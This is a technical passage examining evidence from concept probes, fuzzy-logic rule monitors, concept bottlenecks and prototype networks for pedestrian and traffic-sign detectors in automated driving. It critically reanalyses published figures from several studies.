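The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the numbers in one hidden layer and estimates whether a concept is present. To build one for "leg", engineers run labelled images through the trained network and record the layer's values at every position. They then fit one weight for each feature map, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high on legs and low elsewhere. A last step squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

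$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1a_1+\dots+w_Ka_K+b)}}$$

Suppose a layer has three feature maps, with values of 2, 0.5 and 1 at some position. With weights of 1.5, −1 and 0.7 and a constant of −1, the sum is 2.2 and the probe's output is 0.90, so there is probably a leg at that position.

Training adjusts only the probe, so engineers can add probes to a finished detector without changing its detections. Probes are also tiny. The detector that Feifel, Bonarens and Köster built has 256 numbers per cell, so a probe for it would need 257 adjustable numbers. A large classifier used instead could learn to recognise legs by itself, so its success would reveal little about the detector.

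Probes of this kind go back to two methods. One is *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which tested whether a single feature map is enough to represent a concept. It compared the best single map with a weighted combination of maps, using more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. The combination did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. For outlining a concept in an image, performance peaked at 8 maps for object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many maps also contributed to several concepts. An engineer will therefore usually not find a single map for "leg" in a detector.

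The other method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), also measures whether a concept affects the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples, such as 30 pictures of striped things from a search engine. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer's values for these pictures from its values for random ones. The direction $v$ from "not striped" to "striped" is the concept activation vector. TCAV then calculates how fast the score $h$ of a class would rise if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction:

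$$S = \nabla h \cdot v$$

If the gradient of the "stop" score is (0.6, −0.2) and the vector for "red" is (0.8, 0.6), then $S$ is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, and a little more red would raise the "stop" score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. If 80 of 100 stop-sign images have a positive $S$, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of $S$ doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept that only slightly raises the "stop" score for every stop-sign image has a TCAV score of 1.0.

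Even a set of random pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times, each time with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, red mattered for fire engines and stripes mattered for zebras, as expected.

### What a probe has learned

A probe can be accurate and still detect the wrong thing. On German roads, the only octagonal sign is the stop sign, which is also red and carries the word STOP. A probe for "octagonal" could be right on every photograph by responding to the word. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accuracy alone does not reliably show whether a probe captures the intended concept. It recommends also checking which part of the image the probe responds to, and whether the response survives changes to the image. Noisy data can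 also make a linear classifier's weights point away from the concept, according to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which describes a pattern-based vector that is less sensitive to noise.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, dealt with the octagon problem by generating their own training images. The 7,227 pictures combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, so neither the word nor the colour predicts the octagon. One example is a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

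### Turning a rule into a number

With a probe for each concept, engineers can write rules that connect the concepts to the network's outputs. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used the rule "a body part belongs to a person". In ordinary logic, each statement is either true or false, so an engineer would have to round the probe's 0.90 up to "true". Fuzzy logic works with truth values between 0 and 1. One version, product logic, calculates as follows:

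| Statement | Formula | Leg $a$ = 0.9, person $b$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| not $a$ | $1 - a$ | 0.10 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ | 0.18 |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a + b - ab$ | 0.92 |
| $a$ implies $b$ | $1 - a + ab$ | 0.28 |

The last formula follows from the others. "A leg implies a person" fails only if there is a leg and no person, so it means the same as "no leg, or a person". Putting $1-a$ and $b$ into the formula for "or" gives

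$$(1-a) + b - (1-a)b = 1 - a + ab$$

The alarm is the amount by which the rule falls short of 1:

$$1 - (1 - a + ab) = a(1-b) = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

The alarm is high only when a leg is likely and a person is unlikely. If the detector's value for "person" rises to 0.9, the alarm drops to 0.09.

The software calculates this for every pixel. The value for "person" is the confidence of the detection box that covers the pixel, or 0 if no box covers it. The value for "body part" combines five probes (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) with "or". If the ankle probe gives 0.5 at the example pixel, the combined value is 0.95 and the alarm rises to 0.76.

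Other formulas for "implies" can give different results. One from product logic divides $b$ by $a$ and caps the result at 1. On an empty patch of road where the leg probe gives 0.02 and the detector 0.01, it would score the rule at 0.5 and raise a moderate false alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues rejected this type of formula because it caused many false alarms. With the formula in the table, the alarm on that patch is 0.02.

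### The body-part monitor

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They used everyday photographs from COCO, not driving scenes. COCO's annotations mark people's joints, and the researchers used these to draw rough outlines of body parts, with lines for limbs and circles for eyes, wrists and ankles. The table shows how well the probes' areas matched these outlines, measured as IoU over all test images at the best threshold.

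| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 0.18 | 0.15 |

These values are low, but even a probe that traced a leg perfectly would not match a line of fixed width. The probes find a body part's approximate position but not its shape.

The monitor was meant to find people the detector had missed. It did fairly well on single pixels. A random pixel from a missed person had a higher alarm value than a random other pixel about 83% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 85% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing.

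To score a whole image, the software averaged the alarm over every square of 33 by 33 pixels, roughly the height of a head, and took the highest average. An image counted as faulty if people the detector missed filled at least half of any one square. A random faulty image scored higher than a random faultless one only 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and up to 70% for EfficientDet.

The best F1 scores were 0.466 and 0.755. To judge them, one can compare the monitor with an alarm that sounds for every image. If a share $p$ of the images is faulty, such an alarm has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

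$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Schwalbe and colleagues give the faulty share as 27.7% of 2,693 images without naming the detector, but it is almost certainly Mask R-CNN, judging by their F10 scores. F10 weights recall so heavily that a weak monitor scores best by always sounding an alarm. Its score is then $101p/(100p+1)$, where $p$ is the faulty share. For a share of 27.7% this is 0.975, which equals the best F10 reported for Mask R-CNN. EfficientDet's best F10 is 0.993, which corresponds to a faulty share of about 58%. All six versions of the monitor have the same best F10 on a given detector, as expected if each does best by always sounding an alarm.

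| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty images | 27.7% | about 58% |
| F1 of an alarm that always sounds | 0.43 | about 0.74 |
| Best F1 of the monitor | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Best F1 of the monitor at the default threshold of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

By this measure, the monitor is barely better than a constant alarm, and without tuning it is worse. The monitor can find 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images with a precision of 60%, which Schwalbe and colleagues call an acceptable balance. Flagging every image would find all the faulty ones with a precision of about 58%.

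The monitor is more useful when it flags few images. At a strict threshold, at least 95% of the images it flagged for EfficientDet were faulty, but it found only about one in ten of the faulty images. This would help an engineer collect misses to study, but it would not be enough for a car, where the monitor has to catch every pedestrian the detector overlooks.

The reverse rule, "a person has a body part", is meant to catch the detector's false alarms, which made up only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's predictions and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. The monitor's best F1 was 0.25 for one detector and 0.12 for the other, compared with at most 0.03 for flagging every prediction. The rule worked poorly on very small boxes, which matters because distant pedestrians have small boxes.

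Schwalbe and colleagues also used the body-part rule to select the images that broke it most clearly, then looked through them to work out what was wrong. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when something split the view of a person into separate pieces, and it confused features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. An engineer can act on such descriptions, for example by adding training images of people behind railings.

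The monitor needs only one run of the detector per image, while D-RISE needs thousands, so the monitor is fast enough for a moving car. But it is not independent of the detector, because its probes read the same layers that the detector uses. If reflective strips disturb those layers so much that neither "leg" nor "person" appears, the rule holds and the monitor raises no alarm. It can only catch misses in which the network detected part of the person and then lost that information.

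### Rules for traffic signs

Rules are easier to write for signs, because regulations specify their shape, colour and symbol. Dankworth and colleagues listed eight rules for GTSRB and used them to produce training images. Under one rule, a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is red and octagonal and shows the word STOP.

Their method is a variant of adversarial training. Ordinarily, software slightly changes the pixels of a training image until the network mislabels it, and engineers then retrain the network on such images with the correct labels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to find the change, takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. The variant instead searches for a change that breaks a rule, such as one after which the probes still detect "red" and "octagonal" but the output is no longer "stop". It can also find images on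 which the label stays correct but the octagon probe stops responding, which would not count as a success in an ordinary attack. Fuzzy truth values make the search possible because they change gradually, so the software can calculate which pixels to alter.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) had proposed this a year earlier in a position paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*. They argued that rule-breaking images are a narrower target than wrongly labelled ones, and expected them to be more informative for retraining.

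The 2026 study tested five network designs on GTSRB and on a variant with planted shortcuts. Each 64 by 64 pixel image in the variant has a 5 by 5 pixel square on its left side, with a different colour for each class of sign. A network can learn to identify the class from this colour and ignore the sign. For retraining, the researchers mixed normal and altered images in equal parts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of F1 scores on the original data over five training runs.

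| Training data | Network | Before retraining | After ordinary adversarial training | After rule-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | LeNet-5 | 0.968 ± 0.006 | 0.973 ± 0.001 | 0.975 ± 0.001 |
| GTSRB | M3 | 0.985 ± 0.016 | 0.993 ± 0.001 | 0.993 ± 0.001 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-8 | 0.831 ± 0.114 | 0.907 ± 0.013 | 0.927 ± 0.022 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.917 ± 0.007 | 0.932 ± 0.007 | 0.939 ± 0.004 |
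| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.880 ± 0.001 | 0.990 ± 0.001 | 0.992 ± 0.004 |
| With shortcuts | LeNet-5 | 0.522 ± 0.053 | 0.965 ± 0.007 | 0.965 ± 0.005 |
| With shortcuts | M3 | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.001 | 0.989 ± 0.004 |
| With shortcuts | ResNet-8 | 0.296 ± 0.035 | 0.861 ± 0.050 | 0.881 ± 0.041 |
| With shortcuts | Vision transformer | 0.132 ± 0.025 | 0.926 ± 0.008 | 0.939 ± 0.007 |
| With shortcuts | VGG-16 | 0.689 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |

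The rectangle sharply lowered the scores of four of the five networks. The vision transformer scored 0.132, which suggests that it had learned to rely on little besides the rectangle. M3 was unaffected, so networks of different designs do not always learn the same shortcut from the same training data.

Both kinds of retraining repaired most of the damage. Dankworth and colleagues call the advantage of rule-based retraining on the shortcut data significant for most networks, but the numbers support this only weakly. LeNet-5 and M3 show no difference. For ResNet-8 and VGG-16, the gain is smaller than the spread between runs of ordinary adversarial training. Only the vision transformer's gain of 0.013 exceeds the spread between runs for both kinds of retraining, and the two ranges still overlap slightly.

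In a control experiment, the researchers also retrained the networks on images altered to satisfy the rules better, which should not help if the repair depends on the rules. The vision transformer still recovered from 0.132 to 0.925, so again most of the repair must come from something else. The cause could be the altered pixels in general, or the normal images in the mix if they no longer contained the rectangle. The paper does not report whether the normal images contained it, and it includes no retraining on normal images alone.

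Rule-based training usually protected less well against ordinary attacks than ordinary training did. On images altered by PGD, the vision transformer trained on GTSRB scored 0.689 after rule-based training and 0.866 after ordinary training.

The probes may be the weak point. Before retraining, they recognised colours and shapes almost perfectly, but their average F1 for symbols, such as the word STOP or the number 30, ranged from 0.22 on the vision transformer to 0.65 on VGG-16. Speed-limit signs differ only in their numbers, so the probes are least reliable on the signs that are easiest to confuse. The researchers also kept the probes fixed while retraining the networks. On VGG-16, the average F1 for symbols fell to 0.02 after rule-based training, so an engineer would have to train new probes before using the rules again.

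Rules can also be wrong. One of the eight, as listed, equates "no entry" with a round white sign with a red border, which also describes every German speed-limit sign. A network that labels a speed-limit sign correctly therefore breaks that rule. Schwalbe and colleagues raise a similar concern that rules about pedestrians' anatomy may not hold for everyone and could leave some people less well protected.

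### Satisfying a rule without using it

Dankworth and colleagues also measured *rule compliance*, the share of rules that hold in an image, averaged over all images. The table shows rule compliance and F1 scores before any retraining.

| Network | F1, GTSRB | Compliance, GTSRB | F1, with shortcuts | Compliance, with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.937 | 0.522 | 0.925 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.945 |
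| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.941 | 0.296 | 0.926 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.827 | 0.132 | 0.869 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.910 | 0.689 | 0.908 |

The vision transformer that had learned the shortcut got most signs wrong but complied with the rules better than the one trained on ordinary images, so an assessor who saw only the compliance figures would have picked the wrong network.

A high average score is easy to reach, partly because a rule holds automatically when its condition is false, and most rules do not concern most images. "Red and octagonal implies stop sign" is true of every blue sign, whatever the network does with it. In product logic, the rule's truth value, $1 - a + ab$, equals 1 whenever the condition's truth value, $a$, is 0. The same effect explains why both of the pedestrian detectors that Schwalbe and colleagues tested scored at least 0.975 out of 1 for consistency with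 the body-part rule, since most pixels in a photograph do not show a body part. A fairer score would count only the cases in which the condition is true.

That correction does not help when a concept is merely correlated with the output. Suppose every stop sign in the test images has a green rectangle beside it, and the network outputs "stop" whenever it finds green there. The octagon probe still responds to each sign, because traces of the shape remain in the layer. The rule's condition is met and the output is "stop" every time, so the rule holds, although the octagon plays no part in the decision. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes more generally that a concept can be readable from a layer without the model relying on it, and cites earlier experiments in which researchers removed a property from a model's internal values and the predictions often stayed the same.

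Engineers can test this by changing only the concept. They could edit the photographs so that the sign is round but the rectangle remains, or change the "octagonal" direction inside the layer, and check whether the output changes. TCAV's derivative is a limited version of this test. It measures the effect of only a very small change, and it depends on a vector that may represent the word STOP instead of the octagon.

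### Training concepts to affect the output

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tried to build the connection in from the start. They keep a trained network fixed and attach a new output stage to its last hidden layer. This stage produces a short list of numbers, or vector, for each concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows in what form. The stage computes the output from these vectors alone, and a vector of length zero contributes nothing to it.

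Training adds penalties that enforce three conditions:

- *Necessity*: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that stands for its presence should leave the output unchanged.
- *Sufficiency*: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- *Independence*: the contributions of all concepts should add up to the total effect, with no interaction between them.

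To measure success, the researchers swap concept vectors between similar inputs and record how much each swap changes the output. They then calculate the share of the change that comes from concepts present in the input. For a stop sign, this share is 80% if "octagonal" and "red" account for 0.8 of the change and "blue" for 0.2. In an ideal network, it would be 100%. For birds, they use a simpler test and switch off one concept at a time.

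| Task | With causal training | Same design without it | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation (simulator) | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Car-racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Naming bird species | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Accurate concepts do not guarantee a faithful explanation. The comparison network for birds was a concept bottleneck model, which must predict named concepts and derive its answer from them. It predicted its concepts with 97.7% accuracy, yet more than half of the effect came from concepts that were absent. In the flying and racing tasks, the comparison network did no better than if the effect had been spread evenly over all concepts.

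Most of the improvement comes from the new design. The causal penalties added 6.4 percentage points in the flying task and 2.3 in the game, where the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. In the game, the new design's error in imitating the original driver was 28 times that of the comparison network, although both completed the track.

Labeling errors are a more serious threat. In a separate test on the flying task, making 10% of the concept labels wrong reduced the share of the effect from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy barely changed. Labels for pedestrians' body parts probably contain errors, and an accuracy score would not show the harm.

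Rountree and colleagues did not test their method on pedestrians or traffic signs. They assume that the list of concepts covers the main factors behind the output, which is plausible for signs but hard to defend for pedestrians, because nobody can fully specify a pedestrian. The necessity condition also seems a poor fit for a detector. If the network misses a leg and someone switches the "leg" concept on, a safe detector's confidence that there is a person should rise, but this condition trains the network to keep its output the same.

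The causal guarantee covers only the step from concepts to output. The "octagonal" vector could still respond to a coloured rectangle at the edge of the image, so engineers would have to check each concept as they would check a probe. The explanation also describes the new output stage, not the one it replaces, so it is evidence about the vehicle only if the vehicle drives with the new stage.

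## Does a network built to be interpretable give better evidence?

Heat maps and concept probes are usually applied to networks trained for accuracy alone. Engineers could instead design a network so that people can follow part of its computation, and use that network in the vehicle. The explanation would then be part of the calculation that produced the output.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions call for interpretable models, not explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched everything a network computes would be equivalent to the network and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A stand-in model that agrees with the network in 90% of cases misrepresents it in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

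A stand-in model can match the original model's outputs but misrepresent how the original produces them. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and wrongly suggest that the software uses race.

Rudin argues that heat maps leave too much out. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute", so neither explains the label.

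Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin cites a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Pixels have no such meaning, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. The argument about fidelity also has a gap, because an explanation can be right about part of a computation without covering the rest. Interpretable image networks also explain only part of their computation, since their early layers remain unreadable.

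### Prototypes

Rudin's main example for images is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built to name bird species. Rudin is one of its authors. The network works in four steps:

1. Ordinary layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a few hundred numbers.
2. The network measures the distance from every cell to each of its prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species.
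3. It converts each distance into a similarity and keeps the highest value for each prototype.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

In a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of a woodpecker's head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. These numbers are used directly to calculate the final score, so the explanation of this last stage necessarily matches the calculation.

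During training, each prototype is a point in the latent space with no corresponding picture. Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so the picture a user sees corresponds to the numbers the network uses.

Adding prototypes raised accuracy by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points for two of the six underlying networks and lowered it by 0.3 to 3.5 points for the other four. Three prototype networks combined reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the best ordinary networks of the time, but fully explaining one of their joint decisions can involve up to 6,000 prototypes.

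A picture of a prototype doesn't show which features the match is based on, so people may assume the wrong ones. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by adding an explanation, computed after training, of what each ProtoPNet prototype represents. An inherently interpretable network may therefore still need a post-hoc explanation.

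### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For a stop sign, the list might contain "red", "octagonal" and "carries the word STOP". An engineer can correct a single wrong concept and see whether the label changes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks.

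A probe can find a concept that the network does not use. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by making the network predict only from its concept values. However, most bottlenecks pass on values between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, and these values can carry information beyond whether a concept is present. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that the stage that makes the final prediction may rely on this leaked information rather than on the concepts. That would undermine both the explanation and any corrections people make to the concept values.

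Suppose a sign reader has only two concepts, "round" and "red border", and must distinguish a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h limit. Both concepts are true of both signs, so they can't distinguish the two limits. Training could still lead the first stage to output 0.99 for "round" on a 30 sign and 0.90 on an 80 sign, and the second stage to treat anything below 0.95 as an 80. The network would then identify the concepts and the limits correctly, but its stated reason, "round with a red border", would not explain why it chose one limit over the other. If an engineer "corrected" the 0.90 to 1, the network would misread the 80 sign as a 30.

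This can happen under joint training, in which both stages learn together and adapt to each other. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) also describes independent training, in which the second stage learns from the true concepts. In the example, the second stage would receive two identical lists and could do no better than chance. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 has the same effect. In either case, the engineer could tell from the poor score that the list lacks a concept for the number.

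Engineers can extend the list of concepts until it is complete for traffic signs, but not for pedestrians. Restricting a pedestrian bottleneck to the listed concepts may therefore reduce accuracy, but if other information leaks through, the network's explanations may be false.

A recent driving model shows how hard this is to avoid. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that predicts which of seven manoeuvres a driver is about to make, such as a left turn. The network takes in a video of the road and another that records the driver's gaze, and derives the manoeuvre from 17 named statements, including "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection". It learns to predict the statements and the manoeuvre jointly, so accurate statements would not prove that the manoeuvre prediction depends on them.

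The statements also describe what annotators thought was the reason for each manoeuvre. Some statements are rare, such as the one about nearing an intersection with a green light, which occurs 15 times across three manoeuvres. A tenth of the 1,568 clips are set aside for testing, so the test set would include only one or two of those cases.

### A pedestrian detector with four prototypes

In their 2021 paper on inherent interpretability, Feifel and colleagues transferred the idea of ProtoPNet to pedestrian detection. They started from an existing detector called CSP, whose feature extraction is based on the widely used ResNet-50 network. They added four prototypes to its latent space and made the confidence of a detection depend on the distance between a cell and each prototype. If $d$ is that distance, the similarity is

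$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+0.0001}$$

All 256 numbers in a cell or a prototype lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance is 16.

| Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 9.21 |
| 1 (near) | 0.69 |
| 9 (far) | 0.11 |

The similarities in the paper's plot range from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so even the best matches were about one unit away from a prototype.

The detector then normalises each similarity using the average and spread in the training data, multiplies the four results by learned weights, adds them, and converts the sum to a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the average is 0.2, the spread is 0.1 and all the weights are 1. A near prototype contributes (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 4.9, and a far one contributes −0.9. A cell near one prototype and far from the other three has a sum of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.90. A cell far from all four has a sum of −3.6 and a confidence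 of 0.03, which is below the detector's threshold of 0.1.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{cluster}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{separation}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{centre}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{scale}}$$

The cluster term is small when the cells at pedestrians' centres are close to the prototypes, and the separation term is small when background cells are far from the prototypes. The other two terms come from CSP and penalise errors in the predicted centres and heights.

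Unlike Chen and colleagues, Feifel and colleagues do not replace the prototypes with patches from real images. The explanation for a detected box is therefore that its features are close to, say, prototype 3, and people have to work out what that prototype represents.

### From one requirement to six

The prototypes were meant to make the network fit a safety process. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers must break each high-level requirement into low-level ones until they can write code directly from them. They must also record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code or trace code back to the requirement it serves. ISO 26262 requires tracing too, but Feifel and colleagues chose DO-178C because it focuses on how software is developed.

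Their high-level requirement is that the latent space of a pedestrian detector shall be interpretable. They split that requirement into six others and linked each one to learned parameters.

| Low-level requirement | Learned parameters |
|---|---|
| The latent space has an explicit structure | Prototypes |
| Each cell learns features that describe a pedestrian's centre | Prototypes |
| Confidence comes from an interpretable reasoning process | Prototypes |
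| The threshold for accepting a detection comes from training statistics | Prototypes, normalisation values |
| The contributions of the prototypes combine linearly | Prototypes, their weights |
| The height comes from the same latent space | Prototypes, height layer |

They also traced the requirements to five pieces of source code: the network's architecture, the distance measure, the loss terms, the rule that matches cells to labelled pedestrians, and non-maximum suppression. A reviewer can therefore find out why the normalisation step exists, which is impossible to do for a weight in an ordinary network.

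However, only about 1,300 of the detector's parameters are traced (four prototypes of 256 numbers, the normalisation values and the last layers), while ResNet-50 has more than 20 million. Feifel and colleagues deliberately leave out the feature extraction and consider this reasonable, because learned features are the reason for using a neural network. But the second requirement is that the feature extraction produces similar numbers for all kinds of pedestrians. If it fails to do so for people in reflective strips, the trace leads to the prototypes even though the fault is in the feature extraction.

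The high-level requirement is also unusual for a safety process because it specifies an interpretable latent space but doesn't mention detecting people. A network could therefore satisfy all six low-level requirements and still miss every child. An engineer would have to connect the low-level requirements to a hazard-based requirement, such as detecting everyone within 21 metres.

### The cost in accuracy

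The table gives log-average miss rates on CityPersons, where lower is better. The simplified CSP is the fairest comparison for the prototype detector, because neither one corrects the predicted centres or averages its weights over the course of training.

| Detector | Reasonable subset | Heavily occluded | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CSP | 11.00% | 49.30% | 16.00% |
| CSP without centre correction | 11.40% | 49.90% | 18.20% |
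| Simplified CSP | 14.90% | 53.85% | 21.18% |
| One prototype | 14.72% | 52.31% | 19.82% |
| Four prototypes | 13.78% | 49.18% | 20.68% |

In the like-for-like comparison, using four prototypes lowered the miss rate by 1.12 percentage points, so they did not visibly harm detection. The paper's text gives 15.52% for the simplified CSP, which would make the gain larger. But the table doesn't report the spread between training runs, and a difference of about one point could be chance.

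The prototype detector is still 2.78 points worse than the original CSP. The centre correction accounts for only 0.4 points in the original, so most of the gap probably comes from the missing weight averaging. A prototype detector could use both refinements, but the paper doesn't test one that does.

Feifel's (2025) dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, compares the detectors when both have the two refinements. It scores detection of clearly visible people within 24 metres, the estimated braking distance at 30 km/h, separately from detection of those 24 to 48 metres away. Training produces a series of snapshots of the network, and researchers usually keep the one with the best benchmark score. Feifel first did this for the plain detector, then retrained it and chose the snapshot by the distance-based scores.

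| Detector | Snapshot selected by | Within 24 m | 24 to 48 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Usual benchmark score | 3.75% | 4.10% |
| Plain, retrained | New scores | 2.18% | 5.07% |
| With prototypes | New scores | 0.92% | 6.89% |

The prototype detector did better on near pedestrians and worse on distant ones. But retraining the plain detector and changing the selection rule shifted its results in the same direction and by a similar amount, so the prototypes may not be the cause. The test images contain only 416 clearly visible people within 24 metres, and the difference between 2.18% and 0.92% corresponds to about five of them. Feifel also selected the snapshots using the test images, which makes all the results look better than they would on new images.

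Neither comparison supports the fear that interpretability must cost accuracy. They are too small to show that it improves accuracy.

### What the prototypes stand for

The evidence that the 2021 detector meets its requirements is qualitative, as Feifel and colleagues acknowledge. One plot reduces the latent space for 16 images to two dimensions and shows detected pedestrians clustered around the prototypes, with background farther out. Another compares similarities over the whole test set and shows that detected people are well separated from background but overlap with missed people. Some people count as missed because the network found them but drew a box of the wrong size. Because of the overlap, an engineer could not reliably use the distance to a prototype to flag missed pedestrians.

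In the dissertation, Feifel collected the five pedestrians nearest to each of the four prototypes and found the prototypes' characteristics "hard to distinguish" by eye. The detector groups people in some way, but nobody can say whether prototype 2 stands for people in profile, people in dark coats or something without a name.

This version uses the squared distance without the logarithm, and the values vary surprisingly little. In the dissertation's plots, those for pedestrians and background all lie between about 2.42 and 2.44. The two groups are still separate, and the normalisation step magnifies the small difference between them. But the explanation "this resembles a pedestrian" loses much of its meaning when the distance for an empty patch of road is less than 1% larger than for a pedestrian.

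Suppose this detector misses a road worker because of the reflective strips they are wearing. An engineer could calculate exactly how much each prototype contributed to the low confidence, which no heat map can do. The engineer would learn that the worker's features were too far from all four prototypes, but not that the strips were responsible, because the strips have their effect during feature extraction, which the engineer cannot interpret.

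### Body parts as reference points

Feifel replaced the anonymous prototypes with four named concepts: head, torso, arm and leg. Each concept has a learned reference point, and a cell counts as "leg" if it lies within a learned critical distance of the leg point. This requires images with every body part labelled, so Feifel used SynPeDS, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The comparison network learned to mark the same body parts with ordinary output layers.

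To measure how well the reference points organise the latent space, Feifel defined a cluster quality. Let $a$ be the distance within which 99% of the cells showing a body part lie from its reference point, and $b$ the distance beyond which 99% of the background cells lie:

$$Q = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 1, the quality is 0.9. If the two groups overlap so that $a$ is larger than $b$, the quality is negative. The concept network's average quality over the body parts was 0.91, and the comparison network's was −0.19.

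The exact figure is doubtful. Feifel also calculated a lenient version with median distances, which by definition can never be lower than the strict one, yet the concept network's lenient score was 0.85, lower than its strict score. At least one of the two numbers must have been calculated differently. The silhouette coefficient, an established measure of clustering, rose from 0.10 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect, but the Davies–Bouldin index, another established measure, barely changed. The plotted distances show a much clearer separation than in the comparison network, so the improvement is real, but its size depends on the measure.

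More seriously, it is unclear how cluster quality relates to safety. The training loss directly rewards placing cells close to the right reference point and far from the wrong ones, so a high score is mainly evidence that training worked. The next table compares cluster quality with the miss-rate scores for clearly visible people within 24 metres. Both networks were trained only on computer-generated images.

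| Network | Cluster quality, generated images | Miss score, generated images | Miss score, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison network | −0.19 | 3.76% | 19.79% |
| Concept network | 0.91 | 3.45% | 17.44% |

On generated images, the large difference in cluster quality came with almost no difference in missed pedestrians. With a larger feature extractor, the miss scores were 4.69% and 4.68%. When the concept network was applied to real images from Cityscapes, the street scenes that CityPersons is based on, its cluster quality fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, while its miss score rose fivefold. An assessor who relied on cluster quality would have seen little sign of this domain shift.

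The same caution applies to Feifel's robustness test, which changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the images. The strict cluster quality fell by at most 0.11, but the test did not measure how many more pedestrians the network missed.

The named concepts helped the network mark body parts in real images. For near pedestrians, the overlap with the correct areas (IoU) was 60%, against 48% for the comparison network. Feifel then trained the concept network further on unlabelled real images, treating the network's confident predictions as correct. This lowered the miss score on real images from 17.44% to 8.26%. Training a comparison network on labelled real images still gave a better score, 3.03%.

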